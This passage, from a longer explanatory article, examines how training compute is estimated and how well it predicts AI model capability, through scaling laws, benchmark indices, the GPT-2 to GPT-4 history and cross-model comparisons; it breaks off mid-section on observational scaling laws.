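# Training compute as a leading indicator of frontier AI capability, and where it misled

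## What training compute is and how it is estimated

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The totals for large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are so large that they are written as powers of ten. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, according to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). The largest figure in a public database kept by the research group Epoch AI is roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4.

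For years, people outside the AI companies relied on training compute more than any other number to guess how capable the next model would be. Models trained with more compute had mostly been better, and a company must obtain chips before it can train a model, so people who track the chips should be able to anticipate a better model. Whether training compute predicts capability, and does so early enough to matter, depends largely on what the number counts and who estimates it. Both are messier than they look when compute is reported as a single figure.

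A language model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on its Llama 3.1 models, splits training into two stages. In pre-training, the model predicts each successive token (a short chunk of text, usually a word or part of one) in an enormous body of text, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the correct token slightly more probable. Post-training is all the training after that, including fine-tuning on examples of good answers and, in many newer models, reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more probable.

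Inference-time compute is the computation a finished model uses each time it answers. It grows with the length of the reply, including any reasoning the model writes out beforehand. Training compute does not include it, so a model can do better on a hard problem by reasoning for longer while its training compute stays the same.

### Counting the operations

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains where the short rule for calculating most language models' total training compute comes from. Each parameter can be thought of as a weight on a connection. When a token passes forward through the network, the chip multiplies a number by that weight and adds the product to a running sum. The multiplication and addition each count as one FLOP, so the forward pass takes 2 FLOP per parameter for each token.

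Then comes the backward pass, which finds out how to change the weights. Each layer of the network needs two results here: how the error depends on the layer's own weights, and how it depends on the layer's inputs (the layer before needs this for its own calculation). Either one costs about as much as the forward pass did, which makes 4 FLOP more. The sum is 6 FLOP per parameter per token, or

C = 6 × N × D

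where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model trains on. Text that the model reads twice counts twice.

The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta pre-trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is therefore C = 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) = 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta reports 3.8 × 10^25, but it very likely used the same rule, so the match is only weak evidence that the estimate is accurate. The same caveat applies to GPT-3, whose 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens give 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP.

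Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which divide much of the network into blocks and send each token through only a few of them. Parameters in the idle blocks aren't used for that token, so N has to be the number of active parameters, which can be far below the total. *UberWeb* (2026) counts parameters this way when it applies the rule to a range of open models.

The 6ND rule omits some computation, mainly attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the ones before it. The work in this step grows with the length of the text. NVIDIA, the chip maker, puts one training pass of Llama 3.1 405B over a single sequence at 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP. For the 8,192-token sequences in its benchmark, that is about 9% more than 6ND gives, and attention accounts for nearly all of the difference. The gap can be wider for smaller models. *UberWeb* gives 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which matches 6ND,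 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on 15 trillion tokens. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) gives 9.46 × 10^23, or 31% more, for a model with the same parameter and token counts.

D also counts tokens, so the amount of text it represents depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Llama 3's tokenizer averages 3.94 characters of English per token, compared with 3.17 for Llama 2's. Llama 3 therefore processes about 24% more English text for the same FLOP. The compute figure does not reflect this small gain in algorithmic efficiency (capability per unit of compute).

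### Counting chip-hours

The other method is to multiply the total hours the chips ran by their peak speed, and then by utilisation, the fraction of that speed they actually reached. This method uses no information about the model.

Training Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours on NVIDIA H100s, according to Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page. An H100 can do at most 989 trillion FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format that Meta used. At that speed throughout, the chips would have done 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Meta measured utilisation of 38–43%, which reduces the total to between 4.2 × 10^25 and 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP, 10–24% above the official figure. The attention computation explains part of this difference. Some of the rest is probably time when the chips were assigned to the run but doing no useful work, since Meta's log lists more than 400 interruptions, most of them hardware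 faults.

Agreement this close is possible only because Meta published its utilisation. Without that figure, an outsider would have to use a typical range. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of its database, gives 30–50% for large runs, which would put Llama's training compute anywhere from 3.3 × 10^25 to 5.5 × 10^25 operations. Epoch AI therefore prefers to count operations when it has the information to do so.

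Compute estimates also depend on number format. Chips can store each number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and fewer bits mean less precision but more speed. The H100's peak speed doubles to 1,979 trillion operations per second when it goes from 16 bits to 8. Epoch AI counts an 8-bit FLOP the same as a 16-bit one, so a developer who makes that switch can nearly double a run's recorded compute with the same chips and training time. Estimates are less certain when the format is unknown. For MedBERT, a small medical language model, the developers reported using one chip for one week but didn't report the precision, and that omission alone makes the estimate uncertain by a factor of four. Software also varies in how it counts operations. Some programs count a multiplication followed by an addition as one FLOP, though the convention is two.

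### Which training counts

A training compute figure is usually meant to cover the final version of the model, without the experiments and failed attempts that led up to it, but developers and databases differ on which stages they include. Meta's figure of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP is for pre-training alone. Epoch AI's main figure includes pre-training and the training of any existing model that the developer built on, with fine-tuning listed in a separate column. These differences hardly mattered when post-training was light, but they matter when it involves heavy reinforcement learning. The 6ND rule is also a poor fit for reinforcement learning, because counting only the tokens the model learns from leaves out the compute used to generate its attempts, which is about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token generated.

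Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, creates a larger gap between estimates. *Scaling with Collapse* calculates the compute for Google's Gemma 3 12B, a distilled model, in three ways. Its own training took 1.34 × 10^24 FLOP. Including the compute used to run the larger "teacher" model during distillation raises the total to 2.46 × 10^24, and including the teacher's own training raises it to 5.80 × 10^24. The highest figure is more than four times the lowest, although the model and its benchmark scores are the same. The highest is the right figure for the compute needed to reproduce the model from scratch, while one of the lower two applies if the teacher is already available.

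It can also be unclear which model a compute figure belongs to. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) notes that two models may share a base and differ only by a little fine-tuning, in which case they often, but not always, behave alike.

### Models whose developers publish nothing

When a company discloses neither a model's size nor how many hours the chips ran, Epoch AI uses a third method, which estimates training compute from test results. For each of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models), Epoch fits a curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, and uses it to estimate how much compute a model with the unknown model's score would normally have needed. It combines these results with whatever is known about the developer's chips.

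Estimating training compute from benchmark scores overstates the compute behind a model if its developer has found a better way to train. Epoch AI reduces this error by fitting its compute-versus-score curves to models of similar algorithmic efficiency. It also warns users to exclude these estimates from any study of how compute relates to benchmark scores, because the estimates already assume such a relationship.

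Epoch AI gives each of its estimates one of three grades, based on a 90% confidence interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of 31. Its estimate for GPT-4 is speculative because it rests on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the run. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so an error of a factor of 31 equals a little over two years of growth.

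Estimating training compute now usually involves guesswork. The 2022 table with GPT-3's compute could also list parameters, tokens and FLOP for LaMDA, Gopher and Chinchilla, all large models from Google or its sister company DeepMind. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without such numbers, and Meta's openness about Llama 3.1 in 2024 was an exception among developers of very large models. Ritchie (2026) reported in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that, by December 2026, none of the leading models on her timeline had a compute figure from its developer, and almost none of those from the past year had even a crude outside estimate. Half of the notable models were missing from a broader chart on the website Our World in Data for the same reason.

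The companies have their training compute figures, which Ritchie notes they need for regulatory reporting, since some laws take effect above a compute threshold. In *AI leaders say they want transparency*, Bachler (2026) argues for publishing the figures because progress comes partly from more compute and partly from know-how, and the two have different limits. Chip factories and power plants take years to build, but a better training method may need neither. Without compute figures, nobody outside the companies can tell how much each contributes. Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute* made much the same appeal to researchers earlier.

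### From compute to loss

An accurate compute figure most directly predicts pretraining loss, the model's average error in guessing the next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that really came next, averaged over a large text the model has not seen. A lower loss is better. A loss of 2 means the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens (e^2 is 7.4).

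A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of real training runs, for how loss falls as training grows. In its simplest form it is

loss = floor + k / C^a

where C is compute and the other three quantities come from the fit. The floor is the error that no amount of training removes, because text is never wholly predictable. The rest shrinks by the same fraction every time compute grows tenfold. With an exponent of 0.05, to take a number for illustration, ten times the compute removes 11% of the reducible loss, and the next tenfold increase removes 11% of what is left. So there are steady returns, but only to someone who keeps multiplying the budget. Fuller versions have separate terms for model size and for data, since a developer can split a budget badly between the two, as DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla showed at nearly equal compute.

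Meta used the method before committing to its big run. Its researchers trained small models, from 40 million to 16 billion parameters, on budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP, and found the size with the lowest loss at each budget. They then extended the pattern to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, 3,800 times the largest test budget, and estimated that the best model would have 402 billion parameters and train on 16.55 trillion tokens. They built the 405-billion-parameter model based on this estimate.

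### From loss to capability

Loss does not directly measure the abilities people want from a model. It is an average over all kinds of text, most of which has little to do with whether a model can fix a bug or check a proof. Capability also tends to depend on getting many steps right in a row. A model that gets each step of a ten-step calculation right 90% of the time finishes correctly in 35% of cases, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes correctly in 90%. A modest improvement in average error can therefore greatly change what the model can do, or make no visible difference if the task was already easy or is still far too hard. Comparing losses between companies is even harder, because per-token error depends on how text is divided into tokens and which text the test uses.

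Meta's researchers forecast benchmark scores from training compute in two steps. They first related compute to the probability that a model gives to the correct answers on a benchmark. They then related that probability to the share of questions the model gets right, using an S-shaped curve fitted with data that included the older Llama 2 models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the forecast only slightly underestimated the final model's score on the ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. This is good evidence that compute can predict a score within one family of models, where the data and methods stay nearly fixed. But the test was fairly easy, because the finished model scored 96.9% after post-training, and near the top of an S-curve even a sizeable error in the first step barely changes the predicted score.

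The same paper gives an example of scores rising with hardly any extra compute. Near the end of pre-training, Meta's researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter model on practice problems from two mathematics benchmarks. Its results rose by 24.0% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and by 6.4% on the harder MATH. The 405-billion-parameter model barely improved with the same training. A benchmark score therefore partly reflects the developer's choice of training data, which can have a large effect on a small model's score.

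Single benchmarks have another defect: they wear out. Once the best models all score near 100%, the test can't tell them apart, and a new test that can will give older models zero. A capability index gets around this by combining many benchmarks into one score. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, and Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the statistics behind it. They give every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and assume that

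expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a benchmark should score 50%. The slope says how sharply scores rise around that point. A computer then searches for the values that best fit all known results at once.

The method depends on overlap in which benchmarks the models were tested on. Ho and colleagues had 179 models and 38 benchmarks but only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairs. The method can still place two models with no benchmark in common on one scale if other models' scores link their benchmarks. On that scale, the original GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65. WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reading, is the fixed point, with difficulty 0 and slope 1, so the formula gives predicted scores of 83% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5. A hypothetical hard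 benchmark with difficulty 2.6 and slope 4 would separate the two models much more, with predicted scores of 2% and 55%.

Epoch AI scales its published index so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and only the differences between scores are meaningful. When the index came out, a 5-point increase corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of the tasks a model could complete, measured by how long they take a person. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, which puts it further above GPT-5 than GPT-5 was above Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

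ECI is useful for judging compute because its formula doesn't include compute, so any link between the two is a finding rather than an assumption. But one number can't describe a model that is good at some things and poor at others. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one involving images. Developers can also train towards well-known tests, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that the makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do so more aggressively.

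### What outsiders can see in advance

A leading indicator is a quantity that can be observed before the outcome it is supposed to forecast. Training compute is often described as one, but whether it qualifies depends largely on who is observing it. Meta could choose its budget, run small tests and forecast a benchmark score before pre-training began, whereas outsiders see the chips and the buildings.

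AI chips and data centres are fairly visible. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total AI computing power has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Quarterly chip sales, measured by computing power, have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Individual sites are harder to hide than models, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 of them, with an estimated 44% of global AI compute. In Epoch AI's data, the record for the largest site rose from the equivalent of 80,000 H100s in August 2024 to 300,000 in June 2025. Epoch AI also reports, from OpenAI's internal forecasts, that the company expects its data-centre capacity to grow from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to more than 10 in 2027.

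All of this sets a high upper limit on the compute for the next training run. A site with 300,000 H100s at 40% utilisation could do about 9 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. It could also repeat the pre-training of Llama 3.1 405B in under four days and serve customers for the rest of the quarter, and the two uses would look much alike from outside. Spending totals have the same problem, because they don't show how much went into any one model. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic's bill for computing power and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to almost $10 billion in just the third quarter of 2026.

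Forecasting a model's capability from training compute requires knowing how much compute its training run used, but outsiders learn this late, if at all. Developers who choose to publish parameter counts, token counts or chip-hours do so at release or afterwards. Compute can also be estimated from benchmark scores, but only once the scores are available, and by then anyone can look up how capable the model is.

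## From GPT-2 to GPT-4: how compute became the headline indicator

The practice of judging AI progress by training compute owes much to OpenAI's 2018 blog post *AI and compute*. OpenAI calculated that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. Moore's law, by which the power of chips doubles about every two years, would have produced only a sevenfold increase. Over the next five years OpenAI released GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took roughly a hundred times as much compute as the model before and were much more capable. Compute worked best as a leading indicator for these models, although the 3.4-month doubling trend stopped holding almost as soon as OpenAI published it.

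### The 2018 trend

The post's main chart, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, starts with the image-recognition network that popularised deep learning in 2012 and ends with DeepMind's Go-playing program of 2017. OpenAI estimated each point by counting operations or chip time, and aimed to be right within a factor of 2 or 3. For AlexNet, the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, so AlexNet took about 5 × 10^17 FLOP.

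The chart's data points were accurate, but its trend did not continue. Lyzhov (2021), in *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, added newer systems and found less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten in the three years before. Staying on the trend would have required a model trained with about 100 times GPT-3's compute, at a cost of $0.2–1.5 billion. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that the largest model at the time of GPT-3's release would have used 20,000 petaflop/s-days if the trend had held, whereas GPT-3 used 3,640. By GPT-4's release in March 2023, the same trend line would have reached about 18 million petaflop/s-days, roughly 80 times GPT-4's estimated compute.

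The 2018 trend was a poor forecast of how fast compute would grow. Evidence for the separate claim that more compute makes better models became much stronger in January 2020.

### A formula for loss

OpenAI's 2018 post had only observed that more compute seemed to lead predictably to better performance. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured the effect. They trained many transformers (the type of network behind all the GPT models), with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. When they chose the best model size for each compute budget, the loss fitted

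L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where C is compute and C₀ is a constant. The fit held across eight orders of magnitude, meaning that the largest budget was about 100 million times the smallest. Formulas of the same shape described the effect of parameters, with an exponent of 0.076 over six orders of magnitude, and of data, with an exponent of 0.095 over slightly more than two.

Because the exponent is so small, even a hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by only 21%. Forecasters cared more about the regularity of the effect than its size. Kaplan and colleagues also found that the design of the network hardly mattered within wide limits. Changing the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect on the loss. When loss fell on the text they trained on, it fell in parallel on books and Wikipedia. If all developers used much the same kind of network, an outsider could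 ignore most of the details and look only at the size of the training run.

The compute formula sets no minimum loss, so it had to fail at some point. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that it would contradict their formula for data at about 10^4 petaflop/s-days, or 10^24 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. Beyond that point, it would predict a lower loss than the slowly growing datasets could support. They described this point as many orders of magnitude away. GPT-3 came within a factor of three of it a few months later, and GPT-4 exceeded it by a factor of more than 20.

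They also derived a rule for dividing compute between model size and data. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model five times larger and use only twice the data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, links this advice to the development of very large models such as GPT-3. In 2022, DeepMind showed with Chinchilla that the rule made models too large for their training compute, but the broader finding that loss falls predictably with compute held.

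Kaplan and colleagues measured loss and acknowledged that they had not yet shown whether lower loss meant better performance on useful tasks. They also warned that smooth progress in loss could hide abrupt changes in what a model can do.

### Three models, two steps

GPT-2, from February 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters. Its training compute is uncertain because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many tokens it processed. Epoch AI guessed that it processed a dataset of 3 billion tokens 100 times, according to a comment on the forum post *GPT-4 Predictions*. The 6ND rule then gives 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP. The post assumed a different dataset, so this estimate is accurate to an order of magnitude at best.

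GPT-3 followed in mid-2020 and used roughly 115 times as much training compute as GPT-2. If Epoch AI's guess about GPT-2 is right, both models processed 300 billion tokens, and all the extra compute went into a network more than 100 times larger. GPT-3's dataset was also larger, at 570 gigabytes of text compared with 40 for GPT-2, so its training involved far less repetition.

This step is about as clean a test of scale as the history of AI offers. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, kept GPT-2's design apart from a change to the attention step, and they trained seven smaller versions alongside GPT-3 for comparison. The loss stayed close to the line that Kaplan and colleagues had drawn, for another two orders of magnitude of compute. The task results improved too:

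- On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, GPT-2 had answered 4% correctly. GPT-3 managed 14.6%, and 29.9% when the prompt included worked examples.
- On CoQA, which asks questions about a passage in the form of a conversation, the score rose from 55 to 81.5, and to 85.0 with examples.
- On LAMBADA, where the model guesses the last word of a passage, GPT-2 had been about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 8.6 words. For GPT-3 the figure was 3.0.

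Learning a task from a few examples in the prompt was largely new. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) described the ability as mostly absent in GPT-2. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), the record of a workshop on GPT-3, reports that participants found it remarkable that such abilities came just from a larger model and more data. Several expected even larger models to improve further.

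Not long before GPT-3, sceptics had also cited LAMBADA as evidence against scaling. They pointed out that doubling model size had raised the best score by only 1.5 percentage points, and concluded that growth by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". GPT-3 then beat the record by 8 points without examples and by 18 with them. Part of the larger gain came from the prompt format, because the examples showed that the answer had to be a single word. But the same examples lowered the smallest models' scores, so the format helped only when the model was large enough.

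Other results were less impressive. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a story or set of instructions, GPT-3 scored 79.3%. A model with less than a hundredth as many parameters had already reached 75.4% after fine-tuning on the task, and the best fine-tuned model had scored 85.6%. GPT-3 also did poorly on ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another, and on some reading tests. The extra compute mainly widened the range of tasks one model could do, and someone who needed a model for a single task in 2020 could often do as well with a small one and some task-specific training.

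GPT-4 came out in March 2023. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about 65 times GPT-3's compute. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the model mostly with GPT-3.5, an improved version of GPT-3. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, the score rose from 70.0% to 86.4%. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, it rose from 48.1% to 67.0%. GPT-4's score on a simulated bar exam drew the most attention. It was around the 90th percentile of human test takers, up from around the 10th for GPT-3.5.

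| Model | Release | Estimated training compute | Increase | HellaSwag, with examples in the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | about 3 × 10^21 FLOP | – | – |
| GPT-3 | mid-2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP | about 115 times | 79.3% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 2 × 10^25 FLOP | about 65 times | 95.3% |

Epoch AI cites one measure that covers both GPT-3 and GPT-4. The evaluation group METR rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a person would need. By that measure, GPT-4 could handle tasks 36 times as long as GPT-3 could.

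Progress was also uneven here. GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5 on the writing part of the Graduate Record Examination, and slightly worse on the AMC 10, a mathematics contest for school students. The rise from 57.1% for GPT-3.5 to 92.0% for GPT-4 on the GSM8K word problems overstates the improvement, because OpenAI included some of that benchmark's training questions in GPT-4's pre-training data.

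The share of GPT-4's improvement that came from compute is harder to estimate, because OpenAI withheld the model's size, data, hardware and training method. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the post-training that made the model a helpful assistant, is unlikely to explain the improvement, because OpenAI's report found the same average score on multiple-choice exams before and after it. Most of the exam performance therefore came from pre-training, where better data and algorithms could have contributed alongside compute. *Training compute of frontier AI models*, a 2024 analysis by Epoch AI, attributes about two-thirds of the decade's improvement in language models to scale, but that figure is an average over many models and is weak evidence about any one of them.

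After GPT-4, people commonly expected a new generation of model to take a hundred times the compute of the last and to bring a comparable leap in capability. They based this on two steps, from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Of these three models, only GPT-3's compute is known with any precision, so both ratios rely on a guess about the other model. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, in 2025, was the first model to disappoint many people who held it to this standard.

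### OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4

The GPT-4 report also contains the strongest forecast on record of a large model's performance. OpenAI made two predictions from smaller models that it had trained the same way.

One of OpenAI's predictions was GPT-4's final loss on the company's internal code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI fitted the curve L = aC^b + c to runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The constant c is the floor on the loss, which Kaplan and colleagues had left out. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results, and it was highly accurate.

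The other prediction was for HumanEval, and here OpenAI used runs with up to one thousandth of the compute. The quantity it extrapolated was the logarithm of the pass rate, which is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that work. Averaged over a group of problems, this followed

−mean(log pass rate) = α / C^k

with α and k taken from the fit. The formula shows how a smooth trend can produce what looks like a sudden jump. Take a problem that a model solves in 1% of attempts. The left-hand side is 4.6, using natural logarithms. Suppose a certain multiple of compute halves this to 2.3. The pass rate is then 10%. The same multiple again gives 1.15, and a pass rate of 32%. The curve has done nothing unusual, but the model has gone from almost always failing to succeeding about one time in three.

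OpenAI recorded these predictions before training finished. It had sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty and published the result for the third easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except for the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

The choice of problems limits what this proves. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest. It also restricted the fit to problems that every model had solved at least once in a large number of tries, because the fit uses the logarithm of the pass rate, which is undefined at zero. The method can therefore forecast how an ability will grow only once small models have a trace of it, which excludes the abilities forecasters would most like to know about, those that small models lack completely.

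OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-4 Technical Report that some abilities remained hard to predict. Its example is Hindsight Neglect, a task in which the model must judge whether a bet was worth taking based on the odds, not the outcome. Larger models had been doing worse on it than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the pattern, so extrapolating from the earlier models would have wrongly predicted a further decline. The report also gives no advance forecasts for the bar exam or the other exams, although those results did the most to persuade the public that GPT-4 was a leap.

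Nobody outside OpenAI could have made these forecasts, or can fully check them. OpenAI's charts scale compute so that GPT-4 equals 1, and they omit the actual amount. Outsiders had to start by estimating how much compute OpenAI would use. *GPT-4 Predictions* does this, then derives the best number of parameters and tokens for that budget and calculates a loss from them. Any error in the compute estimate carries through to the loss, which still has to be translated into abilities.

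### Compute becomes a public statistic

OpenAI's 2018 analysis covered 15 systems. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covered 123, going back to 1952. Training compute doubled about every 21 months until 2010, close to the pace of Moore's law, and about every 6 months after that. Sevilla and colleagues also saw a separate group of very large models from big companies, beginning with DeepMind's AlphaGo in late 2015. These models initially used about a hundred times as much compute as the rest, and their compute doubled more slowly, about every 10 months.

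Separating ordinary models from very large ones plausibly explains why earlier studies disagreed so much. OpenAI's trend line ran from ordinary models in 2012 to very large ones in 2017, so it counted a one-off jump between the two groups as continuous growth. Lyzhov's started among the very large models and showed almost no growth. However, the very large group contained only 16 models. Sevilla and colleagues picked them by intuition, justified the choice afterwards, and said they were not confident in the distinction.

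Several of the same researchers went on to build Epoch AI's database, which now holds more than 3,200 systems. In the 2024 analysis, Epoch AI dropped the split and defined frontier models simply as those in the top ten by compute when they came out. It found these growth rates:

- 4.1 times a year for all notable models from 2010 to May 2024;
- 5.3 times a year for frontier models over the same period, slowing to 4.2 after about 2018;
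- 9.5 times a year for language models from mid-2017, slowing to about 5 for the largest ones after mid-2020, when they had caught up with the rest of the field.

Epoch AI summarised all this as growth of 4 to 5 times a year, which became the standard figure. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* still gave 4.4 in September 2025. The number depends on some judgement calls. For example, the frontier rate since 2018 excludes two versions of AlphaGo, whose training compute went mostly into simulating games of Go. Including them lowers the rate to 3.3.

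As a check, Epoch AI projected training compute forward from GPT-3 to March 2023. Growth of 4 times a year gives 1 × 10^25 FLOP and growth of 5 times gives 3 × 10^25, and the estimate for GPT-4 lies between them. This result is less impressive than it looks because the growth rates came from data that included GPT-4. Using only models released before GPT-3, Epoch AI would have had a range of 3 to 7 times a year, which gives 7 × 10^24 to 7 × 10^25 FLOP. The other published trends would have done worse. OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time gives about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, even when restarted from GPT-3, and the 10-month doubling time for large models gives about 3 × 10^24.

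The database is incomplete, partly because it can include only publicly known models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10^23 FLOP, only 156 of which met its criteria for notability. It had compute figures for 44 of the 70 notable base models of 2023. Some figures are estimated from benchmark scores, including the 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP that Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* lists for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Training compute was still a good enough statistic for wide use, and the European Union's AI Act adopted a threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

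### The case for compute, and the doubts at the time

OpenAI had argued in 2018 that progress in AI depends on algorithms, data and compute, and that only compute is easy to count. Algorithmic ideas have no common unit, while compute can be measured in FLOP and compared across decades and very different systems, from the perceptron of 1959 to GPT-4. OpenAI also argued that the compute used to train a single model was more likely to reflect how powerful the best models are than the speed of a chip or the capacity of a data centre.

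Compute also depends on physical resources that cost money, so a forecaster can ask whether a trend is affordable. In a 2018 post, OpenAI estimated that the largest runs used hardware worth less than $10 million, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. It concluded that rapid growth could continue for several more years. This part of the post held up better than the trend line. By 2024, after GPT-4's release and with the loss formulas still holding, Epoch AI called compute "the best predictor of broad AI capabilities we have".

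Garfinkel's *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* argued early on that OpenAI's own data could be a reason to expect slower progress. If compute had been growing much faster than people realised, then the progress they had seen had taken much more compute than they thought, and each unit of compute had contributed less. Such fast growth would also run into limits sooner. Garfinkel compared AI with drug research, where rising budgets for the same number of new drugs are usually a cause for concern. Garfinkel also cited Carey's *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018), which had examined how long the growth could last, for the view that it would meet physical and financial limits within the decade.

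Lohn and Musser later calculated that if training compute kept doubling every 3.4 months, training the largest model would cost more than US GDP by 2026, and that cheaper chips would delay this by less than a year. They expected this trend to end within two or three years, if it had not already, and future progress to come more from better algorithms and specialised applications than from larger training runs.

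They were right about the trend in compute, which slowed from about tenfold growth a year to four- or fivefold. But their conclusion about progress was premature, at least for the next model, because even at the slower rate, GPT-4 used some 65 times as much training compute as GPT-3 less than three years later. Garfinkel's point about returns is harder to settle. Each doubling of compute reduces loss only slightly, as Kaplan and colleagues found, but small reductions in loss had twice come with large gains in ability. The loss formulas did not guarantee that this would continue.

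OpenAI itself had raised another difficulty in an appendix to the 2018 post, which lists important results achieved with modest compute. One is the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, whose model took 0.089 petaflop/s-days to train. AlphaGo Zero, from the same year, took roughly 20,000 times as much. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 are all transformers, but a forecaster who ranked 2017 AI research by training compute would have had no reason to notice the paper.

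## What hundreds of models show about compute and capability

The steps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to GPT-4, all at one company, are weak evidence for a general rule about compute. Researchers have since compared compute with benchmark scores across dozens, hundreds and then thousands of models, which gives a base rate for judging single cases. In these comparisons, compute predicts differences in scores between large and small models well, but it is much worse at predicting differences among large models, which are usually what forecasters care about.

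### Scores against compute

The simplest test is to plot benchmark scores against training compute for every model with a compute estimate. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) does this for two benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions, most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP do little better than random guessing. Above that level, scores rise by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, the hardest tier of the MATH problems, they rise by about 17 points, but with much more scatter. On both benchmarks, newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 outperform older ones trained with the same compute.

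Many benchmarks show this flat start, because scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of compute. Owen (2024) extrapolated benchmark scores by fitting such curves to public models from several developers. The main weakness of these forecasts is that they are especially hard to make before the steep part begins, a point for which Ho and colleagues cite Owen. OpenAI had run into the same problem when it forecast GPT-4's HumanEval results.

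Putting several developers on one curve also assumes that a FLOP produces the same capability at each of them. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) showed in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* that this assumption can fail badly. They compared benchmark scores for 77 pre-trained models from 21 families, where a family is a set of models that one developer trained in the same way at different sizes, such as Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. One weighted combination of the scores, roughly an average of all the benchmarks, captured nearly 80% of the variation between models, and three combinations together captured about 97%.

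Within a family, the main combination followed a straight line:

capability = slope × log(compute) + starting level

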